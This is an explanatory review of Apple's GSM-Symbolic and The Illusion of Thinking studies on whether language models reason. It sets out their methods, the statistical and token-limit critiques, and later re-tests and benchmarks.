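# Apple's studies of the limits of language-model reasoning: GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking

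## What the Apple papers asked and how they defined reasoning

In *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking*, a group at Apple asked whether language models reason or only write text that resembles reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024) changed the details of school maths problems and measured how far the models' scores fell. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) made logic puzzles steadily larger until the models stopped solving them at all. Many people took the results as evidence of a limit on what this kind of AI could ever do, but others disputed both the experiments and that interpretation.

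### Language models and the tests people give them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt included worked solutions to similar problems, or just asked the model to think step by step. According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, this "chain of thought" began as a prompting trick, and AI companies then trained models to do it unasked, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Models trained this way are called reasoning models (Apple's researchers write "large reasoning models"), and the tokens they produce while working towards the final answer are called thinking tokens.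 Models also have an output limit, the largest number of tokens they may produce in one response. If the full written solution to a puzzle exceeds that limit, a model cannot give it, however well it reasons.

The maths problems in *GSM-Symbolic* come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 school word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. In one of them, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call ($31). By late 2024 the best models answered about 95% of GSM8K correctly. But the questions had been on the internet for three years and may well have been in the models' training data. Such contamination inflates scores because a model can give the right answer from something close to memory. Apple's researchers wanted to know how much of the rise in GSM8K scores reflected better reasoning.

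### The authors and the versions

Iman Mirzadeh, Mehrdad Farajtabar and four colleagues posted *GSM-Symbolic* as a preprint in October 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it for 2025. In an appendix to the later version, the authors answer a criticism of their statistics and define "reasoner" more precisely than they had before.

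Parshin Shojaee, the lead author of *The Illusion of Thinking*, did the work during an internship, according to Apple's page for a reasoning workshop it held in 2025. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar, Keivan Alizadeh and Samy Bengio co-wrote both papers, so the two can fairly be read as one line of research. The June 2025 version drew objections within days. In November 2025 the authors issued a revision that included replies to their critics and left out some of the largest puzzles. Apple (2025) announced that they would present the work in December at NeurIPS, another of the main conferences. Some of the best-known objections apply only to the June version.

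### Reasoning and its rival

*GSM-Symbolic* defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Novelty is the most important part of this definition, because a student who writes out a memorized proof produces logical steps without reasoning.

GSM-Symbolic contrasts this with a rival hypothesis, pattern matching, in which the model compares a problem with problems and solution steps from its training data and reproduces the steps that fit best. The paper describes this as more than memorising words. In the phone call problem, a model that had only memorised text could not solve a version with rates of $0.70 and $0.45. A pattern matcher could still recognise a price that changes after a threshold, recall the usual steps (split the minutes, multiply each part, add) and put in the new numbers. On this hypothesis, though, it has no way to check whether the recalled steps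 suit the problem. It should therefore go wrong where a problem looks like a familiar type but needs different steps, and its accuracy should vary between logically equivalent versions of a question. The paper considers this short of formal reasoning because the steps in formal reasoning depend only on the problem's logical structure.

Their later appendix turns the idea into probabilities. Let *o* be an original GSM8K question and *x* the same question with only the names of people and things changed. For a true reasoner, the authors expect

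P(*x* correct | *o* correct) = 1 and P(*x* correct | *o* incorrect) = 0.

Apple's researchers assume that a person either can solve a problem or can't, and that changing a name in it from "Sophie" to "Maria" should make no difference. They concede that this is an idealisation, since people also make slips, but they believe such slips are very rare in simple arithmetic done with pencil and paper.

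*The Illusion of Thinking* examined models' working as well as their answers. It used puzzles in which a program can check every move, including the moves a model tries out in its thinking tokens. Apple advertised a co-author's NeurIPS talk with the message that reasoning is about "how" models solve problems and not just "what" they answer. That is a defensible use of the word, but it means that correct answers alone, however many, could not show that a model reasons.

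### Three claims in one

People who cite these papers often merge three claims. The first is that models are unreliable, meaning they fail after small changes that don't affect a problem's logic. The second is that pattern matching causes this unreliability. The third and strongest is that the limit is fundamental, so bigger or better-trained models of the same kind will have it too.

The papers make these claims with different degrees of confidence. *GSM-Symbolic* reports the unreliability as a finding but introduces pattern matching with the words "we hypothesize". *The Illusion of Thinking* concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though much of the public argument left out the "may".

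Unreliability is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher needs pairs of problems with the same logic and different wording, enough of them to rule out luck, and some assurance that the altered version is no harder. Before GSM-Symbolic, Shi, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and saw accuracy drop sharply, as they reported in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023).

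Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked at changes as small as a single word. They used a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses when only five can race at a time, and turned the horses into bunnies. GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, did significantly worse. Their test counts only the pairs on which a model gets one version right and the other wrong. If *a* is the number of pairs where it solves only the original and *b* the number where it solves only the altered version, then

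z = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

measures how lopsided the failures are. With invented figures of 18 and 6, z is about 2.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction only about once in a hundred tries.

This standard is gentler than Apple's. Jiang and colleagues allow a genuine reasoner to make random slips, as long as they fall equally on both versions. If a model misses five renamed questions it had solved before and solves five others it had missed, it shows no bias by their test, but it is not a true reasoner by the standard in the Apple appendix. It also isn't obvious that people would pass either test. Several of the problems in *A Peek into Token Bias* derive from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda and found that most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank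 teller than a bank teller. That is logically impossible, but the irrelevant description misleads people. If people count as reasoners, being swayed by irrelevant detail can't be enough to disqualify a model. We would have to compare how often people and models are swayed on the same problems.

### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

If a model solves the horse puzzle but fails the bunny one, several causes could produce the same wrong answer. The model may have memorised the answer for horses. Or it may have understood the puzzle but made a mistake in one step, or erred because of the randomness in how models choose their words. Jiang and colleagues also changed the numbers in some of the altered versions, which may have made those puzzles harder.

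In *The Illusion of Thinking*, accuracy falls to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size, but the scores alone can't establish why. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this collapse as a sign of a limit in the models. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accepted that the collapse happened but attributed it to the way the test was set up.

A right answer also doesn't establish that a model reasoned, because the model may have used a shortcut. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Faith and Fate* with the multiplication of long numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (347 × 682 must end in 4, because 7 × 2 is 14), and the first digit is usually easy to guess from their first digits. A model can learn both patterns without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues worked out in advance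 which shortcuts of this kind would succeed on the data, and then found that the models used them.

*Faith and Fate* also provides the best example in the earlier work of evidence for pattern matching. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, so they knew exactly what that part of its training contained. The model was nearly perfect on new questions of the same sizes as those in this training but failed on larger ones, even when the training included the intermediate steps. The researchers then broke the test questions into partial calculations and counted how often each appeared in the training data. They concluded that the model succeeded at least partly because the same partial calculations had appeared in its training.

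Apple's researchers could not do this for the models that mattered most. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, and *The Illusion of Thinking* acknowledges that most of its experiments used models the researchers could only query from outside. This is a problem for their definition as well as their method. If reasoning means reaching a *novel* goal, they cannot be certain which goals are novel to a model without knowing what it has seen. Changing the names and numbers in a problem makes the text new, which deals with the crudest form of contamination, but the type of problem may still be familiar to the model.

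### What would make a limit fundamental

To show that future models will fail, one needs a theoretical argument that applies to every model of the kind, or at least a failure that persists while size, training and prompting all change. A list of failures by existing models is not enough. Dziri and colleagues argued theoretically that because each step in a long calculation builds on earlier ones, mistakes compound and accuracy can fall exponentially with length. But how fast it falls depends on the model's error rate per step, which training can change.

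The evidence suggests that distraction by irrelevant information is not a fixed limit, because training can reduce it. Shi and colleagues reduced the damage in 2023 by telling the model to ignore irrelevant information or by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues found that models were still sensitive to it, but that training them on problems with strong distractors improved their performance, even on kinds of problem outside the training set.

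Pattern matching also doesn't imply a low limit on what a system can do. A system that matches sufficiently abstract patterns and combines them freely might solve almost anything people care about. Conversely, a system that reasons perfectly would still fail a puzzle if the solution exceeded its output limit. The claim of a fundamental limit is the one that matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do, and the one that a single later model can refute.

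### The argument over the word in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the dispute was about how reasoning models solve hard problems, no longer about whether they do. In May an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Quanta Magazine reported that nobody it interviewed denied such results.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that step-by-step working-out improves answers, but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be deleted without harm. Some experiments support this. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought, and researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps in some leading open models had minimal effect on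 the answer. These findings undercut the idea that a model's working-out is a record of its reasoning. They also make it harder to infer from bad working-out that a model cannot reason, an inference that Shojaee and colleagues partly relied on.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University holds a view close to Apple's. He thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that thinking tokens help by prompting recall, much as mumbling to oneself can. He accepts that the models work, but attributes their progress so far mostly to a growing stock of examples and clever reward signals in training, because he thinks that in most cases they are probably not learning the underlying algorithms. His hypothesis now rules out very little. If retrieval can produce a proof that no mathematician had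 found, then describing what models do as retrieval hardly helps us predict what they will fail to do.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the unit distance model "is reasoning like a human would". He called the Apple results wrong and blamed a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. He said the quirk was gone by GPT-5.5. Apple did not make its researchers available to reply.

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode, Mitchell argues that the field lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out correct answers for years until a psychologist varied the test, for instance by having someone who did not know the answer ask the question. He found that the horse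 was watching its questioners, who tensed and relaxed without knowing it.

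## GSM-Symbolic: changing the details of school maths problems

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. The templates have variables in place of the names and numbers, and conditions that keep the problem sensible (the answer usually has to be a whole number, for instance). The researchers generated 50 new versions from each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 tests, each containing one version of all 100 originals.

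GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Twenty-one were small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt began with eight solved GSM8K problems, followed by an instruction to work step by step.

The team also wrote harder versions by adding clauses that change the answer. The 60-minute phone call, for example, originally costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In one harder version, the rate falls again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the call costs 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24. A further clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the price to $18. Each question in a separate set has an added clause that should not change the answer.

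The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Phi-3-mini is a small Microsoft model, and Gemma2-9b-it is a small Google model.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New versions | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
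| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The small models did much worse as the problems changed. The strongest models' scores barely fell, except when the problems included irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on the new versions, and o1-preview did better with an added relevant clause than without one. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the performance of all models drops on the new versions, but their table shows o1-mini scoring 1.5 points higher on them than on the 100 original questions.

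People also get more of the harder problems wrong, so some fall in accuracy is expected. GSM-Symbolic argues that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, and the results for Gemma2-9b-it give this some support. If a model had a fixed chance of error per step, and each clause added the same number of steps, each clause would multiply its accuracy by the same factor. For Gemma2-9b-it, the first clause multiplied accuracy by 0.86 and the second by 0.61. But the paper concedes that a clause doesn't correspond to exactly one step. A conditional discount may also simply be harder than another change of rate.

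Apple's researchers also trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It improved slightly on problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two added clauses. They concluded that more training data would not help models reason better. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since o1-preview scored 94% on the two-clause problems in the same paper.

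### Names, numbers and arithmetic

Changing only the names had little effect. Scores still varied from version to version, but the original score was near the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered the average score and widened the spread, and changing both names and numbers lowered the average slightly more.

Contamination could produce this pattern if models partly memorized the calculations in the original problems. Harder arithmetic could produce it too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule that out by checking the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. The equations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K, 98.3% on the new versions and 97.1% on the two-clause problems.

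Those small differences add up over a solution. If a solution contains four equations and any arithmetic error ruins the answer, such errors would spoil about 4% of the original questions and nearly 7% of the new versions, which accounts for two or three points of an eight-point fall. They can't account for the two-clause results. Even with eight equations per solution, arithmetic errors would spoil about 21% of the answers, and the model got 58% wrong.

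### Could the drops be luck?

Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made the main statistical objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied so much between the 50 tests when only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues replied that chance alone produces variation of this size.

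If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score is

√(100 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 4.1 points.

The paper reports a standard deviation of 2.99 for Gemma2-9b-it. This is less than chance would give, because some templates are easier than others. If *p* is the probability that the model solves a random version of a template, that template contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total score. A template that the model always solves or always fails contributes nothing. Apple's "true reasoner" would always solve or always fail each template, so it would score the same on every test. Gemma's variance is about 9, roughly halfway between zero and the 16.6 of a model equally likely to solve every question.

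The formula also explains why scores varied more on harder problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted as a sign that pattern matching was getting more difficult. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at one half, any model's scores will vary more as its accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, however it solves the problems.

The evidence that accuracy fell at all is weakened by the original score, which rests on only 100 questions. If Gemma's true accuracy is 79%, its 87% on the originals is 1.9 standard deviations too high, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Apple's own test gave a much stronger result because it treated the 87% as exact. The average of 50 tests has a standard error of only 2.99/√50 ≈ 0.42 points, and the drop is nearly 19 times that. But if we use the spread the paper observed, 2.99 points instead of 4.1, the original score is 2.6 standard deviations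 above the average, and luck becomes a poor explanation. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that letting templates differ in difficulty would be more realistic, but they did not have the question-by-question results to do it.

Under their simpler assumption, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Three did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and a version of Mistral-7b) and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results also look doubtful because of a possible copying error. Apple's table gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version identical scores on the new questions, to the decimal, and does the same for the two versions of Gemma-7b, although the pairs are 13 and 17 points apart on the original questions. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed seven roughly independent models together, they found weak evidence of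 a general drop (p = 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest).

They also noticed that the new versions might be harder. In the original question behind Apple's printed example, a child has 62 toys in total, but the template draws that total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition, and estimated that it would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though one template isn't enough to show that the others have the same fault. For Llama3-8b, the estimated effect was under one point.

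Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they and their critics have different ideas of reasoning. They gave the example of a pupil who can do every primary-school question but no secondary-school ones. This pupil scores 50% every time on a test with ten of each, so it makes little sense to model the result as twenty coin tosses. They argued that the same applies to a true reasoner answering a question in which the names have been changed. But they conceded that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

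This is a fair defence of their interest in the spread of scores, but it doesn't make the drop in accuracy more convincing, because a model's scores could vary between versions and still average the same as on the originals. The defence also assumes that people perform very consistently across versions. In the experiments behind *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in everyday problems about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes. People who got a question wrong the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong the second time, so inattention and guessing can't explain all their errors. Apple's assumption is safer for simple sums on paper than for problems like these, but people can evidently solve one version of a problem and reliably fail another.

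In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open-weight models and compared each original question with its own 50 versions, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models. The researchers also confirmed that the new versions used larger numbers across the dataset as a whole, as had been suspected, although Apple had said the range had not grown significantly. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, four of the eight effects were no longer significant.

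To find out what lay behind the eight, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solved examples in the prompt. One format put the known quantities and the goal under separate headings, and another had the model write a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Different models responded to different remedies:

- Gemma-2b recovered when the headings helped it keep track of which number belonged to which thing.
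- Phi-2 recovered only when it could write code, so its trouble was probably arithmetic.
- Llama-3-8B often returned empty answers when the format was unfamiliar, as if it could not follow the format and solve the problem at once.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, lost accuracy only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. The researchers could find no explanation for these two except patterns learnt in training.

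The researchers acknowledge that these diagnoses are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and sensitivity to formatting could account for some of them. Apple's hypothesis is still the best explanation for two small models, which is more than its critics had conceded, but this falls far short of a finding about language models in general.

### Clauses that should not matter

By contrast, the same tests by Ivanova and colleagues showed a statistically significant drop for all 25 models on the questions with irrelevant clauses. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points, GPT-4o 32 and o1-preview nearly 19.

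In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has, and the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, perhaps because similar-looking statements in the training data required subtraction. They report that models often treat a mention of a discount as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context.

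A more charitable explanation is that the question is confusing, since people don't usually mention the size of five kiwis for no reason and school problems rarely contain irrelevant facts. A careful reader might wonder whether the small ones are supposed to count. I expect most would decide that they do, but someone might have meant to exclude them. Another of Apple's examples is more ambiguous. It gives the prices of ten sourdough loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is hard to call a failure of logic because "if" normally introduces something that affects the answer.

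The inflation problem is different because no reading of it makes o1-preview's answer right. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices add up to 162 + 110 + 19 = $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90. If the listed prices are today's, Liam should pay $291, and if they were last year's, he should pay more. The model labelled its reduced figures as last year's prices, then gave their sum as what Liam owes today.

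So the set contains both real mistakes and defensible ones, and its average doesn't show how many there are of each. An independent re-test in 2026 tried to separate them. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause questions, so Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, wrote new ones in the same style, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5) showed almost the same drop as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then checked every added clause and judged only 117, about 12%, to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models' scores fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

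GPT-4o is the most important comparison because Apple had tested it too. If it also improved on the filtered questions, better models can't explain the improvement. One clause that passed the check offered 15% off purchases of 50 or more, in a problem where the customer bought fewer. A model that multiplies whenever a problem mentions a discount should get that kind of question wrong.

GPT-5.5 is likely to call a clause ambiguous if the clause would mislead it, so the filter may have removed some clauses that cause real mistakes along with the unfair ones. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same job, kept 36% of the clauses, and the two models agreed only modestly. But the drops were negligible with either selection. The 117 questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points, but enough to detect one of 30.

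Another experiment in Apple's paper fits its pattern-matching hypothesis badly. The researchers replaced the eight solved examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause. A model that matches patterns should do well on this test, because it can copy the steps. Yet accuracy hardly changed for several models, which the researchers took as evidence of a deeper problem with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that the result might equally suggest that the models are bad at matching patterns. We would also expect it if the models treated the extra clause as relevant because none of the examples contained one. However, examples with their own irrelevant clauses did not help the two models for which the paper describes the result, which is harder to explain charitably.

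### How consistent models are now

The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark that combines Apple's approach of varying the question with repeated attempts at each one. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some smaller models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%.

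These figures probably understate how consistent models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built families only from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The top models' errors also seem to cluster in particular questions that they get wrong repeatedly. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get all sixteen answers in a family right (four attempts at each of four variants) only about 61% of the time, and the top models did better than that.

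According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers in all, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with problems in text.

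## The Illusion of Thinking: making puzzles steadily larger

Some of the GSM-Symbolic results were hard to interpret because adding a clause to a school maths problem makes it longer but may also turn it into a different kind of problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Illusion of Thinking* by using logic puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger.

The Illusion of Thinking also questions how well maths tests measure reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, standard models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. Reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, and further ahead on the 2025 one. Harder problems probably don't explain the wider gap, because human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024. Contamination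 may have raised the models' scores on the 2024 exam, since its problems could have been in their training data.

### The puzzles and the test

The researchers used four puzzles, each with a size *N* that they could increase one step at a time.

- Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks of different sizes. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk you must first move all the others out of the way, and afterwards you must move them all back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move, which gives a minimum of 2^N − 1 moves.
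- Checker Jumping has *N* red and *N* blue checkers at opposite ends of a row, with one empty square between them. The colours must change places. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it can't go back. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. The total is (N + 1)² − 1.
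- River Crossing has *N* actors, their *N* agents and a small boat that cannot cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World has stacks of blocks to rearrange into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

In the last two puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

Apple's researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking tokens. They also compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that were built on the same base, the reasoning model R1 and the standard model V3. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini only on its final answers, because OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning.

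The plan was to analyse 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the listed moves in order. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, so a model that made 250 correct moves and then made a mistake scored the same as one that failed at the start.

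### Three regimes

On small puzzles the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. On large ones the accuracy of both collapsed to nearly zero. The standard models still failed the large puzzles when the researchers gave them as many tokens as the reasoning models, spread over repeated tries, and counted a puzzle as solved if any try succeeded.

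In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. But the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but failed River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves).

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. They then unexpectedly used fewer, although they were far below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models can scale their effort only so far. The June version reports the decline consistently in all three reasoning models, while the November version reports it in "most experiments".

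Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought the decline was evidence of "good judgment". The Decoder reported his argument that the models recognised their limitations and looked for alternatives to writing out thousands of error-prone moves. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he also pointed out that Apple's paper followed a long line of similar work, and that larger models had overcome many of the limits described in earlier papers. His explanation of the decline fits Tower of Hanoi better than River Crossing, because even large River Crossing puzzles have fairly short solutions.

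The researchers also extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its thinking tokens. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early but kept exploring wrong ones, a pattern researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. Past the point of collapse, its thinking contained no correct solutions.

The paper prints two examples of the model's reasoning. In one, a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, the model finds the three-move solution at once and then repeats it six times. It attributes some of this rechecking to the description of the goal, which seems to leave out disk 2. If the prompt did omit it, some of the checking was sensible.

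The other example is a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs. The model loses track of who is on which bank, rejects legal moves, misses a real violation and submits a wrong answer. That is a strange mistake for a pattern matcher, because Apple's prompt illustrated the answer format with a valid solution to the two-pair puzzle, which the model only had to copy.

### Did the models run out of room?

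The most widely shared objection was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, which wrote much of the text. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, intended the paper as "obvious satire" of people who use language models to write scientific papers, and he had not checked Claude's output. Kellogg, in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's later account that a researcher told him real conference submissions were often about as good. Lawsen then corrected the errors but stood by his main criticisms, some of which deserve an answer regardless of who wrote them.

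The comment argued that models failed at Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves would not fit within their output limit. Its original calculation had two errors. It assumed that a model would print the whole list again at every move, which Apple had not asked for and which would take about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens. It also concluded that Claude and R1 would run out of room beyond seven or eight disks, but the formula puts the limit at six. The corrected version assumes that a model writes each move once, at about 10 tokens a move.

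| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

On these figures, neither Claude nor R1 could have given a complete answer for puzzles with 13 or more disks. Apple's June version included puzzles with 15 or more disks, and the November revision removed all those with more than 12. But the output limit can't explain failure at eight disks. The collapse comes too early for that, as is conceded in the corrected comment.

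Twelve disks may still be too many for the token limit. Apple's prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking tokens, and again in the final answer. Two copies of the 12-disk solution take about 82,000 tokens, so a model that followed the instructions would run out of room if the limit covered both the thinking and the answer. The same limit has room for 25 copies of the eight-disk solution.

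### Did they stop on purpose?

The corrected comment relies instead on the idea that models could continue but choose not to. When a Twitter user repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, one model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Apple's researchers replied that the models make mistakes long before length becomes a problem. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 according to their reply, or around move 50 according to another part of the same appendix. With ten disks, it came at about move 100 of 1,023. Sometimes the first error came earlier in a larger puzzle, as when a model got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. An illegal move that early is a mistake rather than a choice to stop, though a model that is saving effort may also check its moves less carefully.

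Apple's filtering complicates the argument, because the researchers left out answers that did not follow the requested format. If a model wrote a summary or a program instead of the full list, the filter probably removed that answer, so it could not have lowered the score. But a correctly formatted list that stopped short would have stayed in and counted as a failure, because the disks never reached the third peg. How much this matters depends on how many answers of each kind there were.

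Two of R1's accuracy figures in the revision show that the number of answers was not always 25. Its accuracy on eight disks was 18.2%, which could be 4 correct answers out of 22. Its accuracy on four blocks was 44.1%, which requires at least 34 answers, 15 of them correct. Filtering could explain a total below 25 but not one above it.

Those figures come from an experiment on another possible cause, the randomness in how models choose tokens. A model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers ran R1 at "temperature zero", where it always takes the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and did so sooner, reaching zero at eight disks instead of nine, and in Blocks World at four blocks instead of 30.

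So unlucky sampling doesn't explain the collapse. But the Blocks World result suggests that temperature zero does some harm of its own, which makes it a poor way to isolate the effect of randomness. A model can also make mistakes without randomness, whenever the most probable token is wrong, and these small errors would still add up over a long answer.

Asking for only a few moves at a time tests both objections better. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, the current position of the disks and asked for just the next few moves. Each new request started from the position those moves had reached, so no single answer came near the output limit or was long enough to be tedious. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still succeeded less often as the puzzle grew,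 and it failed consistently from about eight disks.

Tokens per request also fell once the puzzle was too hard for the model. That counts somewhat against Chan's explanation, since every request was for the same small number of moves. However, one wrong answer failed the whole trial, so the results don't show whether the model couldn't work out the moves or only made occasional mistakes.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This worked worse, and trouble started at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves and kept generating tokens, but went back and forth between the same positions. A lack of output space or a tendency to keep answers short would not explain this behavior.

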